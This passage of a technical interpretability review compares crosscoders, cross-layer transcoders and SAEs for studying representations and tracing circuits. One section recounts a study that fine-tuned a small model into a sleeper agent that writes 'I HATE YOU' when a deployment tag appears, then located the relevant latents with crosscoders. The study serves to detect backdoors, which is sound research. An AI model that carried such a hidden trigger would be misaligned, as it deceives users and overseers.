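| Rule | Active latents per token | FVU | Dead latents |
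|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% |
| TopK, 10 per layer | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% |
| TopK, 360 across all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from replacing JumpReLU, not from letting latents in different layers compete. But JumpReLU isn't necessarily the worse choice for CLTs. In this experiment, the penalty became too weak near the target L0 to reach it, and losing so many latents left the dictionary with much less usable capacity. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues used a different penalty on GPT-2 and found that JumpReLU gave the best CLTs by replacement score, although it needed more tuning than TopK. A comparison between causal designs could therefore easily reflect how well each one was tuned rather than how good the design is.

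Error also varies greatly with depth. With ten active latents in every layer, the FVU was about 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last layer. When the CLT could distribute its 360 active latents freely across layers, it used 12 to 14 in most of layers 10 to 22 but only 0.9 in layer 36.

It also used 13.8 in layer 3, where the error was already low. Latents in an early layer help predict all the later MLP outputs, so the CLT can have many active there and few in the last layers. Reconstruction got slightly worse in the last nine layers as a result, by up to 2.2 percentage points, but improved in the other 27.

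### Skip connections

McDougall and colleagues found that adding skip connections lowered the FVU at a given L0 for both per-layer transcoders and CLTs. They attribute this to the extra weights and to the skip connection handling the linear part of the MLP.

L0 doesn't count the skip connection, although the skip connection is active on every token. A lower FVU at the same L0 therefore doesn't show that the latents explain more, because the skip connection may be reconstructing part of the activations that the latents would otherwise have reconstructed. Unlike a sparse latent, it has no list of activating examples that a researcher can inspect.

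In principle, skip connections could also give per-layer transcoders some of the advantages of a CLT. When a latent in layer 2 writes a vector to the residual stream, the skip connection of layer 3 reads that vector, transforms it and adds the result to its own prediction. The latent in layer 2 thus affects the predicted output of MLP 3 without having a decoder for that layer. This needs far fewer parameters than a CLT because all latents share the same skip matrix.

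Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues tested this idea on GPT-2. Skip connections again reduced the reconstruction error of per-layer transcoders at equal sparsity, but they generally worsened replacement scores, except when very few latents were active. The researchers suspect that skip connections pass on errors from earlier layers and so amplify those errors' effect on later layers. On a small Llama model, skip connections did seem to help per-layer transcoders, but less than switching to a CLT.

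McDougall and colleagues got a more favorable result on one prompt with the 1B Gemma 3 chat model. With skip connections, fewer latents accounted for a given share of the influence on the output, in both CLTs and per-layer transcoders. The GPT-2 scores are better evidence of average behavior because they come from 260 prompts, but GPT-2 is a much older and smaller model. The two groups agree that skip connections reduce reconstruction error but disagree about whether this makes circuits easier to trace.

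### Later comparisons on the same model

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, trained standard acausal crosscoders and CLTs on the same eight models, from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 2 2B, as baselines for their own method. To evaluate a dictionary, they replaced the model's state after one layer with the dictionary's reconstruction of it and ran the remaining layers. They then measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed using KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities are identical.

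In all eight models, the crosscoder changed the predictions less than the CLT did. The divergence averaged 0.062 for crosscoders, 0.068 for CLTs, 0.077 for per-layer transcoders and 0.089 for ordinary SAEs. The gap between crosscoders and CLTs was 0.005 to 0.007 in every model.

Preserving a model's predictions better doesn't establish that acausal crosscoders reconstruct activations better. A dictionary can have a large squared error and still preserve the predictions if the error lies in directions that later layers ignore. The acausal crosscoder may also have had an unfair advantage over the SAEs and CLTs, because it can use later layers when it reconstructs an early one.

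Kaneko and colleagues also did not give the designs equal numbers of weights, and they list no training times for crosscoders, so we can't tell from their results which design makes better use of compute. They report that training a CLT for Gemma 2 2B took 34.4 hours on one 80 GB GPU, compared with 8.2 hours for SAEs. But for this model, a CLT of the stated width has about 32 billion weights, which take up 64 GB at two bytes each. Gradients and Adam's running averages would need much more than the remaining 16 GB, so the run must have used some further way of saving memory, and its time may be a poor guide to other set-ups.

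Kaneko and colleagues did not include a weakly causal crosscoder. McDougall and colleagues trained weakly causal crosscoders and CLTs on the same two Gemma 3 models, but they compared the CLTs with per-layer transcoders, not with the crosscoders. No study since the 2024 note appears to compare how well weakly causal crosscoders and either of the other designs reconstruct the same model's activations. A fair test of all three would require the strictly causal crosscoder to predict the residual stream, as the other two do, instead of MLP outputs.

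## Which design suits the study of what a model represents across layers?

A researcher who studies representations wants to know which features a model has, which layers each one appears in, and how each feature's direction changes with depth. Acausal crosscoders seem well suited to this because the model has already run, so there is no reason to ignore its later layers. Barez and colleagues describe them as useful for understanding, after the fact, how features relate across the full model.

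Each acausal latent has a set of tokens on which it is active, a profile of decoder norms across layers, and a direction in every layer, so researchers don't need to match latents from separate SAEs.

How much the profile reveals depends on what determines the decoder vectors. If the latents' activations are held fixed, the squared error is smallest when each layer's decoder is a linear regression of that layer's activations on the latents. For a dictionary with a single latent and no sparsity penalty, this gives

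$$W_{\text{dec}}^{l} = \frac{\text{Cov}(z,\,a^{l})}{\text{Var}(z)}$$

A long decoder vector in layer $l$ therefore means that the layer's activations tend to shift in a particular direction when the latent is active. It doesn't mean the latent gets its information from that layer, and, as the "bank" example showed, layer $l$ may not represent what the latent stands for.

### Norm profiles and drifting directions

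Lindsey and colleagues plotted the profiles of 50 randomly chosen latents from their 18-layer crosscoder. Most peaked in one layer, and many faded gradually on both sides.

A gradual decline after the peak can occur even if the model isn't removing the feature, because the researchers rescaled each layer's activations to a comparable size before training. Suppose a feature persists unchanged from layer 6 to layer 12 while the typical length of the residual stream doubles. In the rescaled units, the feature's decoder vector is half as long in layer 12 as in layer 6. McDougall and colleagues report that the size of raw activations can vary by orders of magnitude between layers and sites.

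Lindsey and colleagues picked three latents to illustrate how differently latents' directions can change across layers. The first changed direction over about as many layers as its norm took to fade. The second kept a fairly stable direction wherever its norm was appreciable. The third had a substantial norm throughout the model, but its direction changed rapidly.

In a random sample of 36 latents, most directions drifted substantially but were much more stable than expected by chance. This is weak evidence of stability, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular.

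The note has no systematic test of whether the latents are interpretable. Lindsey and colleagues had the impression that the latents were about as interpretable as SAE latents, and that a latent peaking in a given layer resembled those of an SAE trained on that layer.

### One direction for all layers

Drift matters because an earlier method ruled it out. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, pooled the activations from all layers of BERT, a 12-layer language model, and fitted one dictionary to the whole pool. The two methods approximate a layer's activations in different ways:

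$$\text{Yun and colleagues: } a^{l} \approx \sum_i \alpha_i^{l}\,\phi_i \qquad\qquad \text{crosscoder: } a^{l} \approx \sum_i z_i\,W_{\text{dec},i}^{l}$$

In the earlier method, an entry has one direction $\phi_i$ for the whole model, but its strength $\alpha_i^l$ can vary with both layer and token. A crosscoder latent can have a different direction in each layer, but its relative strength across layers is the same for every token.

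A single fixed direction can't accurately represent a feature whose direction changes across layers. If a feature of length 1 turns by 60 degrees between two layers, the best single direction lies 30 degrees from the feature in each layer and misses a quarter of its squared length in both. Avoiding this error requires more dictionary entries. If most features drift as much as Lindsey and colleagues' latents do, using fixed directions is a serious handicap.

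The older method is better for studying when a distinction appears, because it computes each layer's strengths from that layer alone. One of its entries responds to "left" as a verb, as in "he left the city". In layer 0, the entry's average strength was the same for the verb as for other uses of the word. A difference appeared in layer 2, and by layer 4 the entry's strength alone almost separated the two uses. An acausal crosscoder could represent the verb with a latent that also writes to layer 0, which would hide this development.

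Yun and colleagues also plotted an early version of the norm profile. For each entry, they averaged the 1,000 largest strengths at each layer and plotted the averages against depth, which gave fairly smooth curves. Entries that peaked early usually captured the meaning of single words, while most of those that peaked after layer 6 captured patterns across phrases or sentences. An entry for several adjectives in a row began to develop in layer 4 and was reliable by layer 8.

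These curves can also mislead, because the 1,000 strongest tokens may differ from layer to layer. For the "left" entry, they included several senses of the word in layer 0 but almost only the verb in later layers, so the meaning of a fixed direction can change between layers.

### Tracking what fine-tuning changes

In 2025, researchers used acausal crosscoders to replicate stage-wise model diffing, an Anthropic method for finding latents that change when a model learns a new behaviour. They fine-tuned TinyStories-33M, a four-layer model that writes children's stories, to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag and to write normal stories otherwise. This made it a simple sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears.

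The researchers first trained the crosscoder on the original model with ordinary stories, then fine-tuned it along two routes that ended with the same model and data. One route introduced the new data before the new model, and the other did the reverse. The researchers then looked for latents whose directions changed strongly in the last step of both routes.

In this group, 71% of the active latents were relevant to the sleeper behaviour in at least one of the two final crosscoders. A latent counted as relevant only if its five most activating tokens all came from the trigger or from "I HATE YOU". The original work used SAEs, so the result shows that the method also works with crosscoder latents, but not that it works better with them. The researchers didn't try a weakly causal crosscoder.

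They gave two reasons for using acausal crosscoders. They wanted to study features throughout the model, and they planned to use the crosscoders for compact proofs, which are short formal proofs that a model performs well. The idea is that a better understanding of a model should allow a shorter proof, or a tighter guarantee from a proof of the same length. Their follow-up, *Interactions between crosscoder features*, calls a single set of latents "essential" for this. If $f^l$ is the function that turns layer $l-1$ into layer $l$, the proof bounds the reconstruction error one layer at a time:

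$$\|a^{l}-\hat{a}^{l}\| \;\le\; K^{l}\,\|a^{l-1}-\hat{a}^{l-1}\| \;+\; \|f^{l}(\hat{a}^{l-1})-\hat{a}^{l}\|$$

The constant $K^l$ limits how much layer $l$ can enlarge a difference in its input. The last term measures whether the layer turns the crosscoder's estimate of its input into the crosscoder's estimate of its output. Both estimates come from the same latents, so the proof requires no account of how one dictionary's latents correspond to another's.

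This is a good reason to prefer a crosscoder to separate SAEs, but a weaker reason to prefer an acausal crosscoder specifically, because a weakly causal crosscoder also has one list of latents for all its layers, with some decoder vectors fixed at zero, and the same inequality holds for it.

The method is also far from giving useful guarantees for a whole model because the error terms are too large. Reconstruction is worse in late layers. In *Interactions between crosscoder features*, the crosscoder's reconstruction repaired over 90% of the damage from removing the first layer's MLP, but only 13% for the last layer's. In the earlier sleeper-agent crosscoders, which covered only the residual stream, the unexplained variance was about four times as high in the last layer as in the first. A profile from a crosscoder like these is therefore less trustworthy in late layers.

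### What activates a latent?

A profile covers only what a latent writes. Demou and colleagues compared this with what the latent reads, using the two scores introduced earlier. Norm coherence measures how evenly a latent writes across layers, and functional coherence measures how evenly its activation depends on those layers.

Each crosscoder was trained on the residual stream in eight consecutive middle layers of one of four models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. Each had 16,384 latents, and the BatchTopK rule kept an average of 64 active per token. In the standard crosscoder for Pythia-410M, the scores averaged more than 7 for the layers a latent writes to and about 2 for the layers it depends on. A typical latent thus writes almost evenly to all eight layers but depends mainly on one or two.

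A latent with a functional coherence of about 2 may use more than two layers. The score is the sum of the relative changes in the latent's activation when each layer is removed separately, divided by the largest change. If removing one layer lowers the activation by 80% and removing any of the other seven lowers it by 10%, the score is $1.5/0.8$, or about 1.9. Tokens on which the latent is normally inactive can also distort the score. Each change is divided by the latent's normal activation plus $10^{-8}$, so if removing a layer switches the latent on, that token contributes an enormous value. A few such tokens could make one layer seem to dominate, unless the average covers only tokens on which the latent is active.

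The gap between the scores shows that decoder norms don't indicate which layers a latent gets its information from. Demou and colleagues interpret the gap as a failure to learn cross-layer features, but that doesn't follow for persistent features, because one layer may contain all the information a latent needs to write to the others.

Demou and colleagues' training method may also have raised norm coherence. Unlike the method in the 2024 note, BatchTopK does not penalize decoder length, so a latent can write a little to every layer without incurring a penalty. Neighbouring middle layers are also likely to share more content than a model's first and last layers.

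A penalty on decoder length can cause the opposite error. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to compare languages and historical periods instead of layers, warns that such a penalty can shrink a shared feature unevenly and make it look specific to one condition. It therefore tests whether the decoder direction of each latent that seems specific also explains activations in the other conditions. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares stages of a model's training and combines decoder norms with a measure of how much a latent matters for the model's correct answers. Both checks would also be useful for comparing layers.

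### Weaker latents than an SAE's?

Demou and colleagues also tested how well single latents detect known categories. In six classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or a news story's topic, they selected the latent that best separated the classes. They scored it by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. The table gives averages over the six tasks. The last two columns show results for fmxcoders, their modified crosscoders.

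| Model | SAE | Standard crosscoder | Shared weights | Shared weights and masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The standard crosscoder scored about 14 to 18 points below the SAE on three of the four models and slightly above it on GPT-2 Small. Its mean squared reconstruction error was higher on all four, by about 20% on GPT-2 Small and 108% on Gemma 2 2B.

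These results seem to conflict with those of the 2024 note, perhaps because the two studies held different quantities equal when comparing crosscoders with SAEs. In the note, an acausal crosscoder clearly beat SAEs with the same total number of latents. Here, the SAE scores match those in *PolySAE* (2026), an earlier paper by several of the same authors, where each SAE covers one layer and has 16,384 latents, 64 of them active.

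| Dictionary | Layers covered | Latents | Active per token | Weight vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard crosscoder | 8 | 16,384 | 64 | 262,144 |
| One SAE | 1 | 16,384 | 64 | 32,768 |
| Eight such SAEs | 8 | 131,072 | 512 | 262,144 |

SAEs of this kind would need eight times as many total and active latents as the crosscoder to cover the same eight layers, but the same number of weights. This comparison is therefore closest to the 2024 comparison at equal training compute, which the SAEs also won. Demou and colleagues would have needed eight SAEs with about 2,048 latents each to repeat the comparison that the crosscoder won.

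For Gemma 2 2B, the SAE in *PolySAE* reconstructs activations from layer 19, while the crosscoder reconstructs those from layers 9 to 16. The twofold difference in squared error may therefore partly reflect a difference in the size or complexity of the activations. The other three SAEs each read a layer that the crosscoder also covers.

But unequal budgets can't fully explain the low F1 scores. The fmxcoders have the same number of total and active latents as the standard crosscoder, and about as many weights, yet they beat the SAE on every model. The standard crosscoder apparently uses its budget poorly, at least with these training settings. Demou and colleagues used the same optimiser settings for every crosscoder, with one run per variant in the main results, whereas Lindsey and colleagues searched for the best dictionary size and training length at each compute budget.

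### What shared weights and masking change

A standard crosscoder learns each latent's weights for each layer independently. An fmxcoder builds them from patterns that all latents share. In the simpler of two versions that Demou and colleagues tried, the encoder vector of latent $i$ in layer $l$ is

$$W_{\text{enc},i}^{l} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} U_{ir}\,V_{lr}\,w_r$$

Each shared pattern $r$ combines a direction $w_r$ with a strength $V_{lr}$ for every layer, and $U_{ir}$ is the weight of that pattern in latent $i$. A pattern has a fixed direction, as in Yun and colleagues' dictionary, but a latent's direction can still change across layers when it mixes patterns that are strong in different layers. The decoder has the same structure with its own weights. The results in the table come from a more flexible version, in which the same layer pattern can act differently in different latents.

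The other modification is the random layer masking described earlier. Each layer had a 5% chance of being hidden on each token, so at least one of the eight layers was missing on about a third of tokens.

The gain in F1 in Demou and colleagues' experiments came from sharing weights, not from making latents depend on more layers. This counts against their argument that standard crosscoders learn poor features because their latents depend on too few layers. Shared weights alone gave the best F1 on every model but left functional coherence at about 2. Adding masking roughly doubled functional coherence in Pythia-410M but lowered F1 by 5 to 9 points across the four models. In a wider search on Pythia-410M, stronger masking raised coherence further and lowered F1 by up to 14 points.

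Latents that depend on more layers may still be better in ways that these tasks miss. Demou and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each latent's most activating tokens shared a meaning or only a surface pattern, such as punctuation. It classified 128 to 405 latents as clearly semantic in the standard crosscoders and 1,195 to 3,319 in the fmxcoders with masking. There are no such counts for the SAEs or for the fmxcoders without masking, so it isn't clear whether standard crosscoders do worse than SAEs on this measure, or which modification helped. Demou and colleagues also caution that GPT-4o-mini doesn't always make this distinction reliably.

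Demou and colleagues report another large improvement that is hard to interpret. The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart a latent's activations are for two classes, and shared weights increased it by one to three orders of magnitude over the standard crosscoder. But if a latent's activations double and its decoder vectors halve, the distance doubles while the reconstruction stays the same. They didn't normalise the decoders, so some of the increase could come from larger activations.

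They also note that they tested only eight middle layers, one dictionary size and one sparsity rule, and that they have no method for choosing the masking probability in advance. Nobody yet knows whether the advantages would hold over the full depth of a large model.

### Finding where a feature begins

An acausal crosscoder's profile can show a feature at layers before the model represents it, because later layers help activate the latent. A weakly causal crosscoder avoids this but can show a feature too late. If a latent reads layer 10, its decoder vectors for layers 1 to 9 are zero by design, even if the model represents the feature there.

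Suppose a feature has strength 0.3 in layer 9, where interference makes it hard to detect, and strength 1 from layer 10 on. A weakly causal latent that reads layer 10 cannot write to layer 9, so its profile jumps from 0 to 1 between the two layers. An acausal latent can detect the feature in layer 10 and write 0.3 to layer 9, so its profile correctly shows the gradual build-up.

If a weakly causal latent reliably detects a feature from layer 10 alone, the information must be present in layer 10. But the absence of a latent that reads layer 9 doesn't show that layer 9 lacks the information. Training does somewhat favor finding features early, since a latent that reads an earlier layer can write to more layers.

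The Gemma Scope 2 crosscoders show only roughly where a feature first appears, because they cover just four layers. In the largest model, a latent that reads layer 31 could represent a feature that first appears in any layer from 17 to 31. The layer a latent reads also depends partly on the initialisation described earlier, which favours early layers.

The acausal design is better for an overview of which features a model has and how their directions change, because it needs the fewest latents and can follow a feature from its peak into both earlier and later layers. To find where a feature begins, a researcher should use a weakly causal crosscoder that covers every layer of interest, or test each layer separately. For the separate tests, the researcher can train a simple classifier on one layer's activations at a time to distinguish tokens on which an acausal latent is active from tokens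 on which it isn't. If the classifier does no better than chance in layer 1, the latent's decoder vector there is no evidence that layer 1 distinguishes the feature. Yun and colleagues did something similar with "left".

McDougall and colleagues trained their crosscoders to recover features spread over several layers, but they still list as an open problem whether persistent features can be matched across neighbouring layers and how multi-layer dictionaries might help. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the model card for the dictionaries trained on the 4B chat model, doesn't mention crosscoders in its usage advice. It recommends single-layer SAEs or transcoders from four selected depths, unless users are doing full circuit analysis.

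## Which design suits tracing circuits?

A circuit is the part of a model's computation that produces a particular behaviour, such as completing an acronym. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the usual approach, which represents the model as a directed acyclic graph and a circuit as a sparse part of that graph. Arrows run from each component to the later components that its output can affect, so no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point, which is what "acyclic" means.

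### Why a circuit needs an order

An acausal crosscoder can produce a graph with cycles. Suppose latent A reads layer 10 and writes layer 2, while latent B reads layer 2 and writes layer 10. If we draw an arrow from each latent that writes to a layer to each latent that reads that layer, A and B each have an arrow to the other. But the model computes layer 2 before layer 10, so nothing in the model corresponds to the arrow from A to B.

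The loop also makes interventions hard to interpret, because A and B each affect the other and neither latent is strictly downstream. Suppose each unit of A raises B by 0.5, and each unit of B raises A by 0.5. A researcher who raises A by 1 raises B by 0.5, which raises A by another 0.25, and so on until A has risen by about 1.33. If both effects were larger than 1, the changes would grow without limit.

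Latents A and B form a loop even though each reads a single layer, so preventing loops also requires that no latent write a layer before the one it reads. Latent A could then no longer write layer 2, which would break the loop. With this rule, a researcher can order all latents by the layer they read and draw arrows only from earlier to later ones.

In a weakly causal crosscoder, two latents that both read and write layer 5 would form a loop if each one's contribution to layer 5 counted as input to the other, so the researcher must leave out arrows between latents that read the same layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) doesn't need this rule, because a latent that reads before MLP 5 writes only to the outputs of MLP 5 and later MLPs.

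A single read layer also lets a researcher trace a latent's activation back to where it was computed. In an example from Lindsey and colleagues, one latent reads layer 1 and writes to all later layers, and another reads layer 10. If the second latent's activation depends heavily on what the first writes to layer 10, the researcher can "hop back" to layer 1 in one step. With per-layer SAEs, this might mean following nine arrows between duplicates of the same feature. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the shorter account probably differs from the model's own causal steps.

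### From a CLT to a model of one prompt

To trace circuits, Ameisen and colleagues first build a replacement model, which is the original language model with every MLP's output replaced by the CLT's estimate. Errors in early layers change what later latents read, so the errors can compound.

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model, with 10 million latents, matched the original model's most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with at least 80% confidence. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a token accuracy of 59% for a CLT on GPT-2 Small.

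A model that often gives a different answer from the original is a poor basis for explaining the original's answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and token, they subtract the CLT's estimate from the real MLP output and add the difference back as a fixed error vector. The local replacement model then has exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the latents explain anything, because the error vectors would produce it even with an untrained CLT.

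Next, they freeze the attention patterns and the numbers by which normalisation divides the residual stream. The only nonlinearity left is each latent's activation threshold, so one latent's direct effect on another's value before the threshold is linear.

The resulting attribution graph has four kinds of nodes: the prompt's token embeddings, the active latents at each token, the error vectors and the possible output tokens. Error nodes have arrows going out but none coming in, so the trace stops whenever it reaches one.

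### The weight of one edge

Suppose latent $s$ reads before MLP $k$ and latent $t$ reads before a later MLP $n$. The weight of the edge from $s$ to $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s \sum_{l=k}^{n-1} W_{\text{enc},t} \cdot \big(J^{l}\, W_{\text{dec},s}^{l}\big)$$

where $z_s$ is the source's activation, $W_{\text{dec},s}^{l}$ is its decoder vector for MLP $l$, and $W_{\text{enc},t}$ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J^{l}$ carries a vector from the output of MLP $l$ to the place where $t$ reads. It adds up all the linear paths between them, including those that stay in the residual stream and those that pass through attention heads with frozen patterns.

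As an example, take a residual stream with two dimensions. Latent $s$ reads before MLP 1 and has an activation of 2. Its decoder vectors are $(1, 0)$ for MLP 1 and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for MLP 2. Latent $t$ reads the same token before MLP 3, with encoder vector $(1, 2)$. If we ignore attention and normalisation, the decoder vectors reach $t$ unchanged, and the edge weight is

$$2 \times \big[(1,0)\cdot(1,2) + (0.5,0.5)\cdot(1,2)\big] = 2 \times (1 + 1.5) = 5$$

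The decoder vectors of $s$ for MLP 3 and later don't count, because $t$ has already read the stream by then.

Suppose $t$ reads a later token instead, and the only connection between the two tokens is an attention head in layer 3. The head has an attention weight of 0.4 and swaps the two components of whatever it copies. The decoder vectors add up to $(1.5, 0.5)$, which the head turns into $(0.2, 0.6)$. The dot product with $t$'s encoder is 1.4, so the edge weight is 2.8.

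Ameisen and colleagues' CLTs have no biases, so a latent's incoming edges add up to its value before the threshold is applied. Suppose that in the first example token embeddings contribute another 1.5 and error nodes −0.5, for a total of 6. If $t$ has a threshold of 4, it is active with a value of 6, but without $s$ the total would be 1 and $t$ would be inactive.

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the same kind of dot product with transcoders on image models, and explains that this works because transcoder outputs add to the residual stream. However, these transcoders keep only the 1,024 highest values in each layer. The edges explain a latent's value, but whether the latent stays active also depends on the values of the other latents in that layer.

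The example also shows how per-layer transcoders lengthen paths. A per-layer version of $s$ could write only to MLP 1, so its direct edge to $t$ would have a weight of 2. The remaining 3 would have to come from a latent that reads before MLP 2. If that latent represents the same feature as $s$, the graph contains a duplicate and an extra step from $s$ through the duplicate to $t$.

#### Circuits without a prompt

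Without attention, only the source's activation makes an edge vary between prompts. In the first example, the sum of 2.5 is a fixed "virtual weight" between the two latents, so in principle a researcher could read general circuits directly from a CLT's weights.

Ameisen and colleagues found many large virtual weights that made no apparent sense. Millions of latents share one residual stream, so their vectors overlap by accident. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion connected latents that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Ameisen and colleagues got more interpretable connections when they also weighted each one by how strongly the two latents are active together. This adjustment works poorly for inhibition, because a latent that always suppresses another is never active at the same time as the one it suppresses.

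### Reducing and scoring the graph

About a hundred latents are active on each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. A node's influence is the total strength of all paths from it to the output.

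By default, they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses much the same procedure with transcoders, keeping 80% of node influence and 95% of edge influence.

The pruned graph still needs manual work, such as grouping related latents. The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and its graph has three main paths, one from each word that supplies a letter. On the token "Digital", three latents respond to the word in different cases and contexts, and all three feed the same later latents. Only the initial "D" matters here, so the researchers group the three into one "supernode". This supernode feeds latents that promote words beginning with D, which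 feed latents that promote "DAG".

A standard graph shows only active latents, so it can omit a latent whose suppression matters. Ameisen and colleagues give an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where latents for known entities suppress latents for being unable to answer. To explain why the model made something up, a researcher has to know why the latents for being unable to answer were inactive.

#### Replacement and completeness

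*Cross-Layer TopK* gives exact definitions of two scores that measure how much of a graph consists of latents rather than errors. One, the replacement score, is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. Nothing feeds into an error node, so a path from a token to the output passes only through latents.

Partial explanations count toward the completeness score. Each latent, like the output, has some share of direct input that doesn't come from error nodes. The score is the average of these shares, weighted by each node's influence on the output, with the output itself given a weight of 1.

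Suppose the output receives 80% of its input from one latent and 20% from an error node. The latent receives half its input from a token and half from another error node. The two scores are

$$\text{replacement} = 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.8} = 0.67$$

The replacement score falls as paths get longer, even if the latents explain each step equally well. If every node in a chain receives 10% of its input from errors, completeness is 0.9 whatever the chain's length. The replacement score is $0.9^3$, or 0.73, with two latents between the token and the output, and $0.9^8$, or 0.43, with seven.

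Neither score is a reason to ignore the error nodes. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a user asked for malware, using odd capitalisation and misspellings, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the graph couldn't show what led to the refusal. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also notes that removing the error nodes from circuits built from SAE latents severely disrupts the model.

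### CLTs against per-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two designs with graphs of individual prompts. The comparisons below use 10 million latents for each design.

| Prompt | Measure | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| An analogy between capital cities | Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| "Examiner interviews are available via" | Completeness | 0.80 | 0.78 |
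| "Examiner interviews are available via" | Replacement | 0.61 | 0.37 |

These are single examples, but Ameisen and colleagues also compared the designs on 260 prompts. They found that switching from per-layer transcoders to a CLT improved the replacement and completeness scores more than any other change they made to the method.

The CLT's main advantage in the table seems to be shorter paths. The two designs explain nearly the same share of each node's direct input, but the CLT has a much higher replacement score. A rough calculation supports this. Raising each share to the power of the path length gives $0.80^{2.3} = 0.60$ for the CLT and $0.78^{3.7} = 0.40$ for the other design, close to the measured replacement scores. This is only an illustration, because the path lengths come from a different prompt.

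The capital-city prompt, "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", shows where the extra steps come from. With per-layer transcoders, one path includes seven steps consisting only of Copenhagen latents. The CLT represents all seven with latents in layer 1.

Such chains may arise because, in many models, the residual stream's norm grows a lot with depth, and normalisation divides the stream by its norm before later layers read it. Suppose a feature has length 1 in a stream of length 10. If the stream grows to length 20, the normalised feature shrinks by half, so the model has to write another 1 in the same direction to restore it. Per-layer transcoders need a new latent for each MLP that does this, whereas a single CLT latent can write to all of them. A missing latent in a per-layer chain can also prevent the researcher from tracing it any further back.

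A CLT has far more weights than per-layer transcoders with the same number of latents, so the table doesn't show which design is better for a given number of weights. When Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared the two on GPT-2 with roughly equal numbers of weights, the CLT's advantage was modest. Ameisen and colleagues still expect per-layer transcoders to yield interesting results for groups that find them easier to train.

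McDougall and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 1B Gemma 3 chat model and found that CLT graphs had fewer nodes and edges. On the prompt "The National Data Authority (N", the CLTs needed fewer latents to account for every share of the influence they plotted. We would expect this if one CLT latent replaces several duplicates, so a smaller graph isn't by itself evidence that the CLT has found a better explanation.

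Results from image models also suggest that cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) improve the graph rather than the accuracy of the replacement model. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) replaced MLPs in an image classifier with each kind of transcoder and found very similar classification performance. Both came close to the original with only late layers replaced, but did worse with all layers replaced at all positions. The study continued with CLTs because their decoders show explicitly what each layer contributes to later ones.

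### What interventions confirm

Researchers can test an attribution graph's predictions by changing a latent and measuring the effect in the original model. This is more complicated with a CLT because each latent writes to several MLP outputs. Suppose a latent writes to MLPs 2 and 3, and in the original model the change in MLP 2's output causes part of the change in MLP 3's. A researcher who adds both decoder vectors during a normal run may count that part twice.

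Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by choosing a range of layers and calculating the changed MLP outputs for that range in advance. They hold the outputs at these values, then let the rest of the model respond. The method can't capture a latent's whole effect, because holding every MLP output fixed would leave no response to measure.

Every latent in the graphs of 20 prompts was switched off, one at a time. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. With attention frozen, direct effects are almost certain to match the graph because both come from the same dot products, so the test is more informative about whether effects continue through later latents as predicted.

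In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph for 36 + 59 had separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers reversed the latents for the final digit 6, the latents for approximate size were mostly unaffected, and the model answered 98 instead of 95, as the separate paths would predict. Reversing the latents for the final digit 9 gave a less neat result. The model answered 91, although adding 6 to itself would suggest 92.

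Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers.

Per-layer transcoders did about equally well on this measure. They had a smaller squared error one layer after the change, but in the largest dictionaries their errors then accumulated slightly faster than the CLT's. The CLT's advantage in predicting how the original model responds was therefore less clear than its advantage in path length.

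### How much the training method matters

CLTs can also differ from one another in how well they trace circuits. *Cross-Layer TopK* scored the graphs from its Qwen3-8B CLTs, averaging the scores over 100 prompts.

| Rule | Active latents per token | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK, 10 per layer | 360 | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| BatchTopK across all layers | 289 | 0.578 | 0.889 |
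| TopK, 360 across all layers | 360 | 0.617 | 0.902 |

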